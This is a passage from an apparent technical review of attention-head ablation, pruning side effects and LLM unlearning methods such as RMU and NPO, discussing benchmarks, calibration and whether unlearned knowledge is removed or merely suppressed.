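Node 0 also has a connection back to itself, and cutting that loop did more damage than any other single cut. According to the researchers, evolution added the loop instead of removing the harmful input, although the program's settings made it easier to remove a connection than to add one. Silencing node 0 along with all 11 of its connections, including the loop and the harmful input, hardly changed the score.

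This experiment shows that harmful leftovers are possible, but not how common they are in language models. The network is tiny and was produced by random mutation, whereas language models are trained in small steps. The network also scored far below the human average of 1,652 points, so a longer search might have removed the two harmful nodes.

### Heads that do almost nothing

Training can also leave parts that make little difference either way. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for such heads in 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. They compared 12 ways of spotting an inactive head. The one that worked best for most models compares the size of a head's output with that of its neighbours:

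$$\text{score}_h=\frac{a_h}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}a_j}$$

where $a_h$ is the average length of head $h$'s output vector over all positions in the text, and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. With a threshold of 0.1, a head counts as inactive if its output is less than a tenth of the layer's average.

The researchers zeroed the inactive heads and measured accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic subjects. On average, they could zero 12.2% of a model's heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's. The share ranged from 5.8% in a Qwen model to 20.6% in an OLMo model. These figures are slightly optimistic because they come from whichever method did best on MMLU for each model.

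The researchers chose the inactive heads afresh for every question, so a head that was inactive on one question could be active on the next. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 12% of the heads are useless. The researchers also describe earlier work on Llama 2 7B, in which the effect of zeroing a head could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub, a site for computer code. Someone who tested such a head only on Wikipedia might delete it as useless and make the model worse at code.

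A head that adds almost nothing to the residual stream has little effect on the model's answers, so deleting it can't raise the score much. Since deleting SmolLM3's three heads produced a large gain, they were almost certainly active on the arithmetic questions.

### Later training

An attention head might have helped while the model was learning to predict text but have no use in the finished assistant. For example, a head that helps predict the layout of web pages would lower the loss during pretraining but do little to help the assistant answer arithmetic questions.

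There isn't much evidence on how often this happens. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared head scores in an OLMo model before and after three later stages of training, and in several Llama and Qwen models before and after their later training. The distribution of scores hardly changed. But the scores measure things like the strength of a head's output, not how the model uses it. A head could keep exactly the same output while later layers learned to use it for something new.

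The unknown-name direction in Gemma 2 seems to have a function that a benchmark could miss. Studying its original role in predicting text would not have revealed that it makes the chat version decline to answer.

### Functions that users don't want

Even if a deleted part was lowering the training loss, users may not miss it. Web text contains spelling mistakes, and people who misspell a word once often misspell it again. A head that makes "definately" more likely once it has appeared in a text therefore lowers the training loss. Deleting that head would improve the model's writing, even though the model would become worse at predicting web text.

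A more serious example is reciting training data, which GPT-2-XL did much less after losing most of its attention heads. Reciting a passage lowers the loss if the passage appears again in training, but the passage may contain someone's address. In both examples, the argument is right that the deleted part had a function the benchmark missed, but most users would be glad to lose that function.

Other functions, such as following the examples in a prompt, are good or bad depending on what the user needs.

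### Losses on rare inputs and changed answers

Researchers who prune models to make them smaller usually check whether the models stay accurate, and some have also looked for other losses. Their work is only indirect evidence about deletions that raise a score, because accuracy in these experiments mostly stayed level or fell.

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), an early study of image classifiers, reports that pruned networks kept nearly the same overall accuracy but became worse at classifying rare kinds of image and more sensitive to corrupted images. People also found it harder to classify the images on which pruned and intact networks disagreed most.

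Average scores easily hide this kind of loss. If one kind of image makes up 1% of a test and accuracy on it falls from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point. A one-point gain on the other images would more than offset that.

There is a mathematical reason to expect more damage on unusual inputs, which Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads for Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, set out. If pruning changes the weights by $\delta$, the loss changes by approximately

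$$\nabla L\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

where $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss and $H$ describes its curvature. On data like the training data, training has brought the slope close to zero, so only the curvature term remains. On blurred or noisy images, the slope isn't zero. If it points in the same direction as $\delta$, and the loss also curves more steeply there, pruning does more damage than it does on clean images.

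Both conditions held at least approximately when the researchers tested one pruning method on two sets of images. But the formula is reliable only for small changes, and removing several heads from every layer is a large change.

Deleting almost any part of a model could hurt its performance more on unusual inputs, even if that part had no special function. A drop on those inputs is therefore weak evidence that the part existed to handle them.

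*Accuracy is Not All You Need* reports that up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong when language models were compressed. Models with many flips also did clearly worse than the originals in multi-turn conversations judged by GPT-4. Singh found a median flip rate of 7.2% even where compression left accuracy unchanged.

Flips show that compression changed the model, but they don't show that the deleted parts had a function. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) separates three steps: compression shifts the model's probabilities, some shifts change which token is most likely, and some of those changes lead to a different answer. If two tokens were nearly tied, even a small, meaningless shift can change the answer.

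### Calibration after pruning

The closest thing to a direct test of the argument is to check whether a pruned model that keeps its accuracy has lost something else. Gabetni and colleagues pruned heads from an image classifier and from BERT, an early Google language model that they had fine-tuned to judge whether a film review is positive. They used a common method, which estimates each head's effect on the loss and removes the heads with the smallest estimates. They then trained the pruned models further to recover lost accuracy.

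| | Heads per layer | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, ImageNet photographs | 12 → 8 | 80.67% → 80.68% | 0.71 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| BERT, film reviews | 12 → 6 | 92.55% → 92.43% | 0.27 → 0.35 | 0.05 → 0.06 |

Accuracy hardly changed, and for BERT the difference was one review out of 872. But log loss got worse in both models, and the probability that the image classifier typically gave the correct category fell from 49% to 45%. The classifier also got worse at detecting unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 54.5% of unfamiliar ones, up from 50.3%.

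The changes in ECE are small, and rounding to two decimals makes them look more precise than they are. The extra training could also have caused them. Before that training, the pruned image classifier's accuracy was only 66.5%, but its ECE was still 0.01. The comparison doesn't include an intact model given the same extra training, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the missing heads.

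Pruning can also improve calibration. In a second experiment, Gabetni and colleagues pruned attention heads from a CLIP model, which matches images to written descriptions. They chose the heads by how much each mattered for both accuracy and recognising unfamiliar images, and did no extra training. The table gives averages over nine sets of images.

| | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
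| Intact | 73.65% | 0.98 | 0.087 |
| Pruned | 71.91% | 0.99 | 0.040 |
| Intact, with rescaled logits | 73.65% | 0.90 | 0.040 |

Pruning more than halved the calibration error but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Dividing all the logits by one fixed number, which the researchers fitted on 5,000 images, gave the same improvement in calibration without changing any of the model's answers (last row). It also improved the model's log loss, which pruning did not.

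BERT's calibration also improved when the researchers chose heads this way and skipped the extra training. Its ECE fell from 0.05 to 0.02, though it got about seven more reviews wrong. Removing heads therefore doesn't always worsen calibration, and the choice of heads matters.

### Longer lists of possible answers

A system that has to be reliable can return several possible answers instead of one. A method called conformal prediction makes the list long enough to include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026), in *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, used it to measure what pruning costs. In one of their tests, a model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, such as "company", "artist" and "village". The procedure is:

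1. Take 1,024 labelled examples that played no part in training or pruning. For each, compute minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct category.
2. Sort these numbers and take the 923rd smallest as the threshold. (This is 90% of 1,025, rounded up.)
3. For a new entry, list every category whose number is at or below the threshold.

The lists then contain the correct category at least 90% of the time on average, however bad the model is, provided that the new entries resemble the labelled examples. A worse model produces longer lists, and one that did no better than chance would list nearly all 14 categories.

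Removing half the weights made the lists longer. The average length went from 1.43 categories to 2.31 for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and from 4.5 to 8.9 for Llama 3 8B. Accuracy also fell, from 96.3% to 93.4% for RoBERTa and from 78% to 61% for Llama, so an accuracy test would have revealed a problem in both models. It might have understated the problem in RoBERTa, since a drop of three points doesn't suggest lists 60% longer.

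Comparing two pruned versions of the same model is a better test of whether accuracy misses something. Shihab and colleagues removed half of the weights from Qwen2.5-1.5B in several ways. One version had an accuracy of 35.2% and needed 9.2 categories per list, while another had an accuracy of 31.9% but needed 8.4. Neither difference appears to be due to chance. Both are poor models for this task, but anyone choosing between them by accuracy alone would have picked the one with the longer lists.

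### Fairness in summaries

A summary of four positive and four negative reviews should give both sides about equal weight. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *Less Is More?*, tested whether pruned models still do this. They used several methods to prune three models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, removing up to 40% of the weights, and had them summarise product reviews and political tweets.

The summaries generally became less balanced as Huang and colleagues removed more weights, sometimes without a matching loss of quality. The size of the effect varied a lot with the model, the task and the pruning method. They measured quality and balance on different sets of texts, so the summaries that stayed good may not be the ones that became less balanced.

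Their own pruning method did better. It gives each weight the score

$$\frac{|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert}{|G_{ij}|}$$

and removes the weights with the lowest scores. Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight, $X_j$ is the input it receives over a set of sample texts, and $G_{ij}$ measures how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the model's loss. (They also rescale $G_{ij}$ so that it doesn't dominate.) The method therefore removes weights that receive weak input but have a strong effect on the output. Most pruning methods would avoid some of these.

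Balance stayed about the same or improved with this method, and human judges found its summaries fairer than those from other pruning methods. The researchers hypothesize that such weights carry some of the model's bias. If so, the weights had a function that a test of summary quality would not measure, and removing them was an improvement.

### Brain damage that improves performance

Neurologists have long faced a similar problem, because brain damage occasionally makes a patient better at something. Kapur (2011), in *Paradoxical functional facilitation and recovery in neurological and psychiatric conditions*, describes patients who outperform healthy people on some task, and others in whom a second injury reverses a problem caused by the first. Researchers first demonstrated the second effect in cats, according to *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference*. Damage to the cortex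 disrupted the animals' visual attention, and further damage deeper in the brain restored it. *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* cites a matchstick puzzle that 82% of patients with damage to the side of the frontal lobe could solve, compared with 43% of healthy people. A common explanation is that the damaged area had been inhibiting another one. These gains can come with serious harm. Some people with frontotemporal dementia develop a new drive to make art, and *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia* links this to a loss of inhibition that may also affect their social behaviour. But dementia damages many areas at once, so a patient's social problems may not come from the same damage as the art. Researchers can avoid this difficulty in a model by deleting a single head, and they can put it back afterwards.

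### Observations that would separate the explanations

Several explanations could account for a higher benchmark score, but they predict different results on other measurements. For each explanation, the table gives an observation that would favour it over the others.

| Explanation of the gain | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Chance | The gain disappears on new questions |
| Answer format | The gain disappears when the tester compares the probabilities of fixed answers |
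| Removal of a constant output | The gain appears under zero ablation but not under mean ablation |
| Harmful leftover | The gain holds up on new questions, and log loss falls or stays level on every other kind of text |
| Conflict between tasks | The model gives more wrong answers on another task, and switching the part back on for that task alone corrects them |
| Loss of a limit on confidence | On other text, the model's first choices hardly change but its log loss rises, and dividing the logits by a fixed number undoes most of the rise |
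| Loss of the ability to decline | The new right answers are mostly on questions the intact model declined, along with many new wrong ones |

More than one of these can be true of the same deletion, since a head can do several things. It is hardest to establish that a head was a harmful leftover, because however many tasks are tested, deleting it might lower the score on an untested one. A lower score on any other task is enough to rule this explanation out.

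When a deletion causes a loss somewhere else, the loss could be general damage that any deletion might cause. Deleting random parts of similar size is a useful comparison. If those deletions cause the same loss, there's no reason to think the original part had a special role.

Stronger evidence comes from what neurologists call a double dissociation, in which damage to one area harms one ability but not another, and damage to a second area does the reverse. Gabetni and colleagues came close to this with their image classifier. They made two pruned versions, each with eight heads per layer. One kept the heads that mattered most for accuracy, and the other kept those that mattered most for recognising unfamiliar images. The first was more accurate (73.4% against 71.1%), and the second was slightly better at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones (AUROC 0.819 against 0.808). Different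 heads seem to matter for the two abilities, although the difference in AUROC is small.

Even a clear double dissociation doesn't show what a part is for. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe an experiment in which Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games would still start. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, but no transistor is for a particular game. Those transistors perform simple operations that only one of the games happened to depend on.

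If deleting the three heads made SmolLM3 worse at answering questions about a passage, that wouldn't be enough to call them "passage heads". But the label hardly matters to someone deciding whether to delete them, because the model would be worse at those questions whatever the heads were called.

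## Unlearning and its side effects

A researcher who deletes an attention head removes a known part and then finds out what the model can no longer do. In unlearning, the developer first chooses what the model should lose and then changes the weights through training. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that the new weights are no easier to interpret than the old ones.

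Unlearning aims to lower the score on the forget set and leave all other scores unchanged, whereas the search for harmful heads in SmolLM3 aimed to raise the score. A drop in score can mislead in the same ways as a gain, because a model that writes nonsense or avoids a certain answer letter scores badly even if it still has the knowledge.

### RMU, WMDP and MMLU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge from language models. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They cover topics close to dangerous knowledge, so that the test doesn't spread the knowledge itself. Researchers usually pair WMDP with MMLU, a test of academic subjects. After unlearning, the WMDP score should fall to about 25%, the score for guessing among four options, and the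 MMLU score should stay the same.

The method is called RMU, for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It doesn't train on the model's answers. It changes the residual stream at one layer, $\ell$, in these steps:

1. Draw a random vector $u$ of length 1 and keep it fixed.
2. Run a passage from the forget set through the model. At each token, measure the squared distance between the stream and $c\,u$, where $c$ is a large number.
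3. Run an ordinary passage through the model and through a frozen copy of the original. At each token, measure the squared distance between the two streams.
4. Add the two measurements and adjust the weights of layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$ to make the total smaller.
5. Repeat with new passages, alternating between biology and cybersecurity.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\Bigl[\frac1T\sum_{t}\lVert M(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\Bigr]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\Bigl[\frac1T\sum_{t}\lVert M(t)-M_0(t)\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

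where $M(t)$ is the stream at token $t$ in the model under training, $M_0(t)$ is the same in the frozen copy, $T$ is the number of tokens in the passage, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second part. If the first part were zero, later layers would receive the same oversized vector at every token of a hazardous passage, so they couldn't tell what the passage was about.

Li and colleagues used RMU to unlearn biology and cybersecurity. They left out chemistry because they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities. MT-Bench, in the last column, grades conversations on a ten-point scale.

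| Model | WMDP, biology | WMDP, cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

WMDP scores fell almost to the level of guessing, and all six general scores fell slightly. Zephyr's MMLU score dropped by one point, but its scores in some subjects dropped much more. *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9% and computer security from 65.0% to 45.0%, while college computer science lost only one point. MMLU has 57 subjects, so the loss in virology lowers the average by less than half a point.

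Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU had removed too much, since they had wanted to keep introductory virology and computer security. Their choice of ordinary text probably contributed, because it did little to protect the subjects closest to the target. They had collected biology and computing texts for that purpose, but RMU worked better with general encyclopedia articles because the related texts retaught the model some of the forgotten material.

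Later methods also tend to change the MMLU average very little. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) tested many methods on three sizes of Llama 3, and nearly all kept MMLU within two points of the original model's score. The exception lowered the largest model's score from 67.0% to 55.3%. According to *MLUBench* (2026), a single round of unlearning may do only slight general damage to models that handle both text and images, but the damage accumulates over repeated rounds, which matters to a company that receives deletion requests every month.

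### Scores that rose outside the target

The largest gains come from Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*. They used a variant of RMU that pushes the stream on hazardous text away from its original position, in the direction of a chosen vector. The vector could be random, as in RMU, or could represent a concept. To get a "truth" vector, they trained a simple classifier to separate true from false answers in half of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and used the classifier's weights as the direction.

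They made other vectors from prompts. In a prompt with "Text: Japan" followed by "Label:", it is unclear what the model should write. Replacing "Label" with "Capital" makes the task clear. They got a "capital" vector from the difference between these two kinds of prompt, and made a similar vector for GSM8K word problems by comparing prompts with and without five worked examples.

| Model and test | Intact | Unlearned, random vector | Unlearned, matching vector | MMLU, intact → matching vector |
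|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, TruthfulQA | 55.0 | 55.9 | 62.3 | 58.4 → 54.9 |
| Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA | 42.6 | 42.9 | 49.9 | 59.6 → 53.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, capitals | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 | 58.4 → 54.8 |
| Mistral 7B, capitals | 11.9 | 7.7 | 70.4 | 59.6 → 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 10.1 | 6.8 | 47.2 | 71.8 → 58.7 |

Some of these gains are far larger than those from deleting heads, but forgetting doesn't seem to have caused them. With a random vector, the models forgot roughly as much in four of the five rows, but their scores rose by less than a point or fell. Dang and colleagues also added the truth vector to an intact model's stream as it ran, without changing any weights. This again raised TruthfulQA scores but didn't selectively remove the hazardous knowledge.

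The intact models also did better when the prompt explained the task. Zephyr and Mistral each named 91.5% of capitals when asked for a capital, and Qwen2.5 solved 81.8% of the word problems after five worked examples. Training had built part of the effect of a good prompt into the weights, but it also lowered scores on other tasks. After training with a vector for naming the language a person speaks, Zephyr got 0.7% of capitals right without an instruction, down from 24.6%.

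One gain did occur with a random vector. On antonym questions with no instruction in the prompt, Mistral rose from 1.2% to 14.6% and Zephyr from 6.1% to 14.6%. The scores move in steps of about 1.2 points, which suggests that there were 82 questions and that Mistral went from one right answer to twelve. By McNemar's test, an imbalance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But this was the best of eight results with random vectors, and each result came from one particular vector, so another run might not repeat it. The prompt format could also explain the gain, since the intact Mistral scored 59.7% when the prompt asked for an antonym.

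*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-point rise in one score outside the forget set. The score measures how often a model answers correctly when the examples in its prompt follow a misleading pattern. Unlearning with RMU alone lowered it slightly, from 53.4% to 51.6%. It rose to 71.4% only after a second round of training, called ReVa, which moves the model's residual stream on forgotten topics towards a direction linked to admitting ignorance. Here too, the score rose when training added a direction.

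Other reported gains are within noise:

- *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares two unlearned models on 13 general measures. Eight were higher with the new method, but every difference was within 1.2 standard errors, so the paper describes general ability as preserved and not improved.
- In *Forgetting-MarI* (2025), one method raised GPT-2 Large's score on the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions, from 23% to 24%, with an error of one point either way.

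The ARC results also show that a poorly chosen test can hide damage. Plain gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, cut the model's score on the easier half from 46% to 24%, about chance level. On the harder half, the score fell only from 23% to 22%, because it was already about chance level before unlearning.

*Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) makes a better case that forgetting can help. In it, models unlearn one dataset while they learn another. Unlearning QASC, a set of science questions, during fine-tuning on GSM8K improved the GSM8K result by 5.38% over ordinary fine-tuning. Most other pairs of datasets also gave an improvement. Old knowledge may have interfered with learning the new task. But the paper compares two newly trained models, so it doesn't show that removing knowledge from a finished model makes it better at anything.

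There is little evidence that forgetting by itself raises scores on unrelated benchmarks. Researchers also have less reason to look for such gains than when they delete attention heads, because they choose unlearning settings by how little other scores change.

### The 2024 critique and later tests

Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024. In 82% of them, the researchers judged success with one set of questions about the forgotten material and a separate set about everything else. Thaker and colleagues argued that this separation made the methods look better than they were.

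Researchers replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the biology forget set. This shouldn't matter, since the right answer stayed in place, and the intact Zephyr generally did slightly better than before. The RMU model's accuracy fell by about 28 points, to near the level of guessing. A student who asks the unlearned model an ordinary biology question could get a wrong answer because the question mentions a virus.

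A second experiment used TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. After some unlearning methods, models could still answer questions about the authors they were meant to remember, but they did much worse when the same prompt included a question about a forgotten author, often refusing the whole prompt. Thaker and colleagues also showed that TOFU was easy to score well on without changing the model. A filter that replaced the reply with an apology whenever it found a forgotten author's name scored between 99.7% and 100%.

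Several later studies use broader tests. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares 12 methods on written answers, multiple choice, mathematics and following instructions. It finds that methods which push the model away from its old answers can damage its writing more than multiple-choice scores suggest. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) tests the same facts through direct questions, fill-in-the-blank questions and multiple choice, and finds that forgetting in one form often doesn't extend to the others.

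*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an unlearned fact can still be inferred from facts that the model has kept. After unlearning, a model may no longer identify Mount Fuji as a volcano but still describe its crater as formed by volcanic activity. Unlearning had removed less by this measure than the usual tests indicated.

However, the old tests are still common. Gu and colleagues list their reliance on WMDP as a limitation, and Dang and colleagues used WMDP and MMLU for most of their checks on forgetting and general knowledge.

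### Word probabilities on unrelated text

Most of the words in a forget set are unrelated to the information the model is meant to forget. If a developer wants a model to forget that John Doe is a carpenter, the word "carpenter" should become less likely after a question about John Doe's job, but not in an article about furniture. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning is this selective.

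The researchers made a model forget a tenth of TOFU using negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model to give the forgotten answers less probability than the original model did. They then took 100 passages from Wikipedia, found the tokens that also occur in the forget set, and recorded how much probability the model gave each one. For comparison, they used a model trained only on the TOFU authors to be remembered.

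The NPO model gave these tokens 0.12 less probability on average, and for many of them the probability fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Even a small share of such tokens would noticeably raise the average log loss on ordinary text. This can easily go undetected on MMLU, because the usual scoring compares only the logits of A, B, C and D.

The damage is avoidable. Scholten and colleagues proposed another method, which repeatedly trains the model on its own answers, favouring those that differ from its original ones. With this method, the changes on Wikipedia text were small and centred on zero. Pruning can also distort a model's confidence without changing its accuracy, but NPO's distortion is concentrated on particular words, so an average over all tokens would partly hide it.

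### Made-up answers about forgotten topics

A low WMDP score doesn't show whether a model will answer a question about an unlearned topic with "I don't know" or with something made up. Gu and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods on Zephyr 7B and Llama 3 8B, using open-ended versions of WMDP's biology questions. They counted how often the model declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. When it did, they asked again to check whether it would still do so.

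| Model | Admits ignorance at first | Admits it both times |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

RMU removed most of the model's ability to answer these questions, yet the model admitted ignorance slightly less often than before. For example, it invented a description of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks. When asked about the same drug, an NPO model repeated meaningless tokens. Both results count as successful forgetting on WMDP, but only the invented description would mislead a patient.

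Training the RMU model to say "I don't know" helped at first, but when asked again, it kept to that answer in only about 41% of cases, compared with about 75% with ReVa. A model fine-tuned to decline without RMU also refused often, but it still answered many multiple-choice questions correctly, so it had learned to decline without forgetting much of the material.

The multiple-choice tests gave a misleading impression of success. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, always last, and models unlearned by gradient ascent or NPO chose it often. When they replaced the text with "I like the weather in California", the models chose it about as often. When the extra option could appear in any position, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the sentence about California 17.7% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The models had chosen the last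 option because they were avoiding A to D.

### Comparing the features of the two models

All these tests require someone to guess in advance where the damage might be. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to find side effects without choosing a test first. Their method, MNEME, runs the same ordinary text through the original and altered models and compares their internal activity.

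It uses a crosscoder, a separately trained network related to the sparse autoencoders that researchers used to study known and unknown names. If $a$ and $a'$ are the two models' internal vectors at the same layer for the same token, the crosscoder computes one list of features, $z$, and reconstructs both vectors from it:

$$z=\text{TopK}\bigl(\Psi([a;a'])\bigr),\qquad \hat a=zD,\qquad \hat a'=zD'$$

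Here $\Psi$ is the trained encoder, TopK keeps only the strongest features, and row $j$ of $D$ or $D'$ is the vector that feature $j$ contributes to the corresponding model. If a feature's vector is long in $D$ and short in $D'$, unlearning has weakened that feature.

Kassem and colleagues trained crosscoders at layer 14 on about 200 million tokens of general text and obtained roughly 100,000 features per pair of models. They used a language model to write a short description of each feature, such as "statistical significance", based on the passages that activated the feature most. They then used a language model to turn the descriptions into subject names.

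They applied this to three models after RMU and compared the predicted subjects with the MMLU subjects whose scores had changed. MNEME's accuracy was 96% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 98% for Zephyr 7B and 92% for Llama 3 8B. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 95%.) Random choice scored 47%, and GPT-4o, when asked which subjects sounded related, did much worse than MNEME.

These figures may overstate how well the method works. In several of the paper's other tests, precision is exactly 100% and accuracy equals the share of side effects found, as would happen if every item on the list were a real side effect. A tool that flagged everything would then score 100%. The paper reports only accuracy for the RMU test, so false alarms could have gone uncounted there too. On a different model, fine-tuned to write insecure code, MNEME found 63% of the affected subjects.

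The RMU test also used MMLU to decide which side effects were real, so MNEME could be credited only with damage that MMLU scores for each subject already show. MNEME's main attraction is that it might find damage in areas no benchmark covers. Kassem and colleagues describe its findings as correlations, which a controlled experiment would have to confirm.

### Absent or suppressed knowledge

A model may fail to name a city because it never learned the name or because its later layers suppress the answer. Dang and colleagues say that their method may only mask knowledge. Researchers look for such masking by measuring a model's internal state, but they had rarely checked whether those measurements work. Kaleem (2026) tested them in *Compared to What?* by building models in which it was known whether knowledge was masked.

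Kaleem invented 156 people and assigned each a birth city from a list of 12. The training data taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, two small models, the cities of 108 of them, and 48 of those were to be forgotten. The remaining 48 people never appeared in training. There were three kinds of reference model:

- Present: the model learned all 108 facts and kept them.
- Absent: the model trained without the 48 facts, so it never knew them.
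- Suppressed: the model learned the facts and then unlearned them with its lower layers frozen. Those layers compute exactly what they did before, so the facts must still be there.

Kaleem compared models only at points where they had forgotten most of the target facts, kept most of the others, and not become much worse at predicting ordinary sentences. The comparison used AUROC, which here is the chance that a forgotten fact scores higher in the tested model than in the absent one. The two models look alike at 0.5 and are easier to distinguish the further the value is from 0.5 in either direction.

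Asking the models questions couldn't separate suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge. The AUROC was 0.52 to 0.55 with the original wording and 0.51 to 0.58 with new wording. Internal measurements separated the two better. The table gives the results for Qwen3, including models unlearned with NPO and RMU in the ordinary way.

| Measurement | Suppressed | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier reads the city from the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
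| Highest score of the city in the middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| How much faster the model learns the facts again | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the right city in the output | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

All four measurements detect the suppressed knowledge, but they give conflicting results for RMU. The RMU model's classifier results resemble those of a model that never knew the facts, while its relearning speed resembles that of a model that still holds them. Kaleem concludes that a classifier at chance level isn't enough to show that the knowledge has been removed, and recommends reporting both kinds of measurement.

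The test in the last row is the only one that flagged every unlearned model, and it needs only the model's output probabilities. A model that never learned about a person should have no tendency to rank that person's real birth city below other cities. The absent Qwen3 model gave the right city an average log-probability of −11.4. The suppressed models averaged about −70. The NPO models were 23 to 46 lower than the absent model, and the RMU model was 8 lower.

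Part of that drop is a side effect that also appears for people outside the forget set. For the 48 people whom no model had learned about, NPO lowered the log-probability of the assigned city by 10 to 17. Scholten and colleagues saw a similar effect on Wikipedia text. RMU's effect on those 48 people was too small to distinguish from zero. NPO also made Qwen3 worse at predicting ordinary sentences, and in two of three runs the model forgot enough only after Kaleem relaxed the limit on that damage.

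The models in this study were small, the facts were single words, and freezing the lower layers is only one way to hide knowledge. The comparison also needs a matched model that never learned the facts. Kaleem could afford to train several, but training a large one is usually too expensive, which is why developers turn to unlearning.

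## How to check for hidden costs before removing a part

Anyone who plans to permanently delete part of a model should first check what else the deletion changes. Research on overconfidence offers useful examples. Researchers in that area try to improve calibration and treat lost accuracy as a possible side effect, whereas heads are deleted here to raise accuracy.

### Interventions against overconfidence

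Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, asked two 3-billion-parameter models factual questions, then asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 99. To find the parts that raise this number, they took wrong answers that the model was confident about and replaced them in the conversation with the right ones. This often made the model less confident, and the researchers looked for the parts responsible. Swapping in a different wrong answer lowered confidence almost as much, so these parts seem to respond to whether the answer is the model's own, and hardly at all to whether it is right.

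They then intervened on ten of these parts, only when the model outputs its confidence. Mean ablation replaced each part's output with its average over the conversations with swapped answers. Steering, a gentler method, subtracted a fraction of the average difference between the original and swapped conversations. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and on MMLU. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

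| | PopQA, ECE | PopQA, Brier | MMLU, ECE | MMLU, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.171 | 0.265 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.269 |
| Steering at half strength | 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.243 |

Mean ablation cut the calibration error by 96.9% on PopQA but by only 3.1% on MMLU, where the Brier score got slightly worse. A developer who tested only PopQA would have greatly overestimated the benefit on MMLU.

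Even on PopQA, mean ablation did less well than its low ECE suggests, because steering had a better Brier score. A model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy $A$, has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of $A(1-A)$, which is 0.16 at 20% accuracy. Mean ablation may therefore have pushed nearly all of Llama's confidence ratings to the same low number, which would be well calibrated but wouldn't help identify mistakes.

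A simple formula also fixed the calibration on PopQA without changing the model. It converts stated confidence into a probability and, when fitted on half of the answers, reduced the ECE on the other half to 0.008. Zhao and colleagues say they were not trying to beat such methods.

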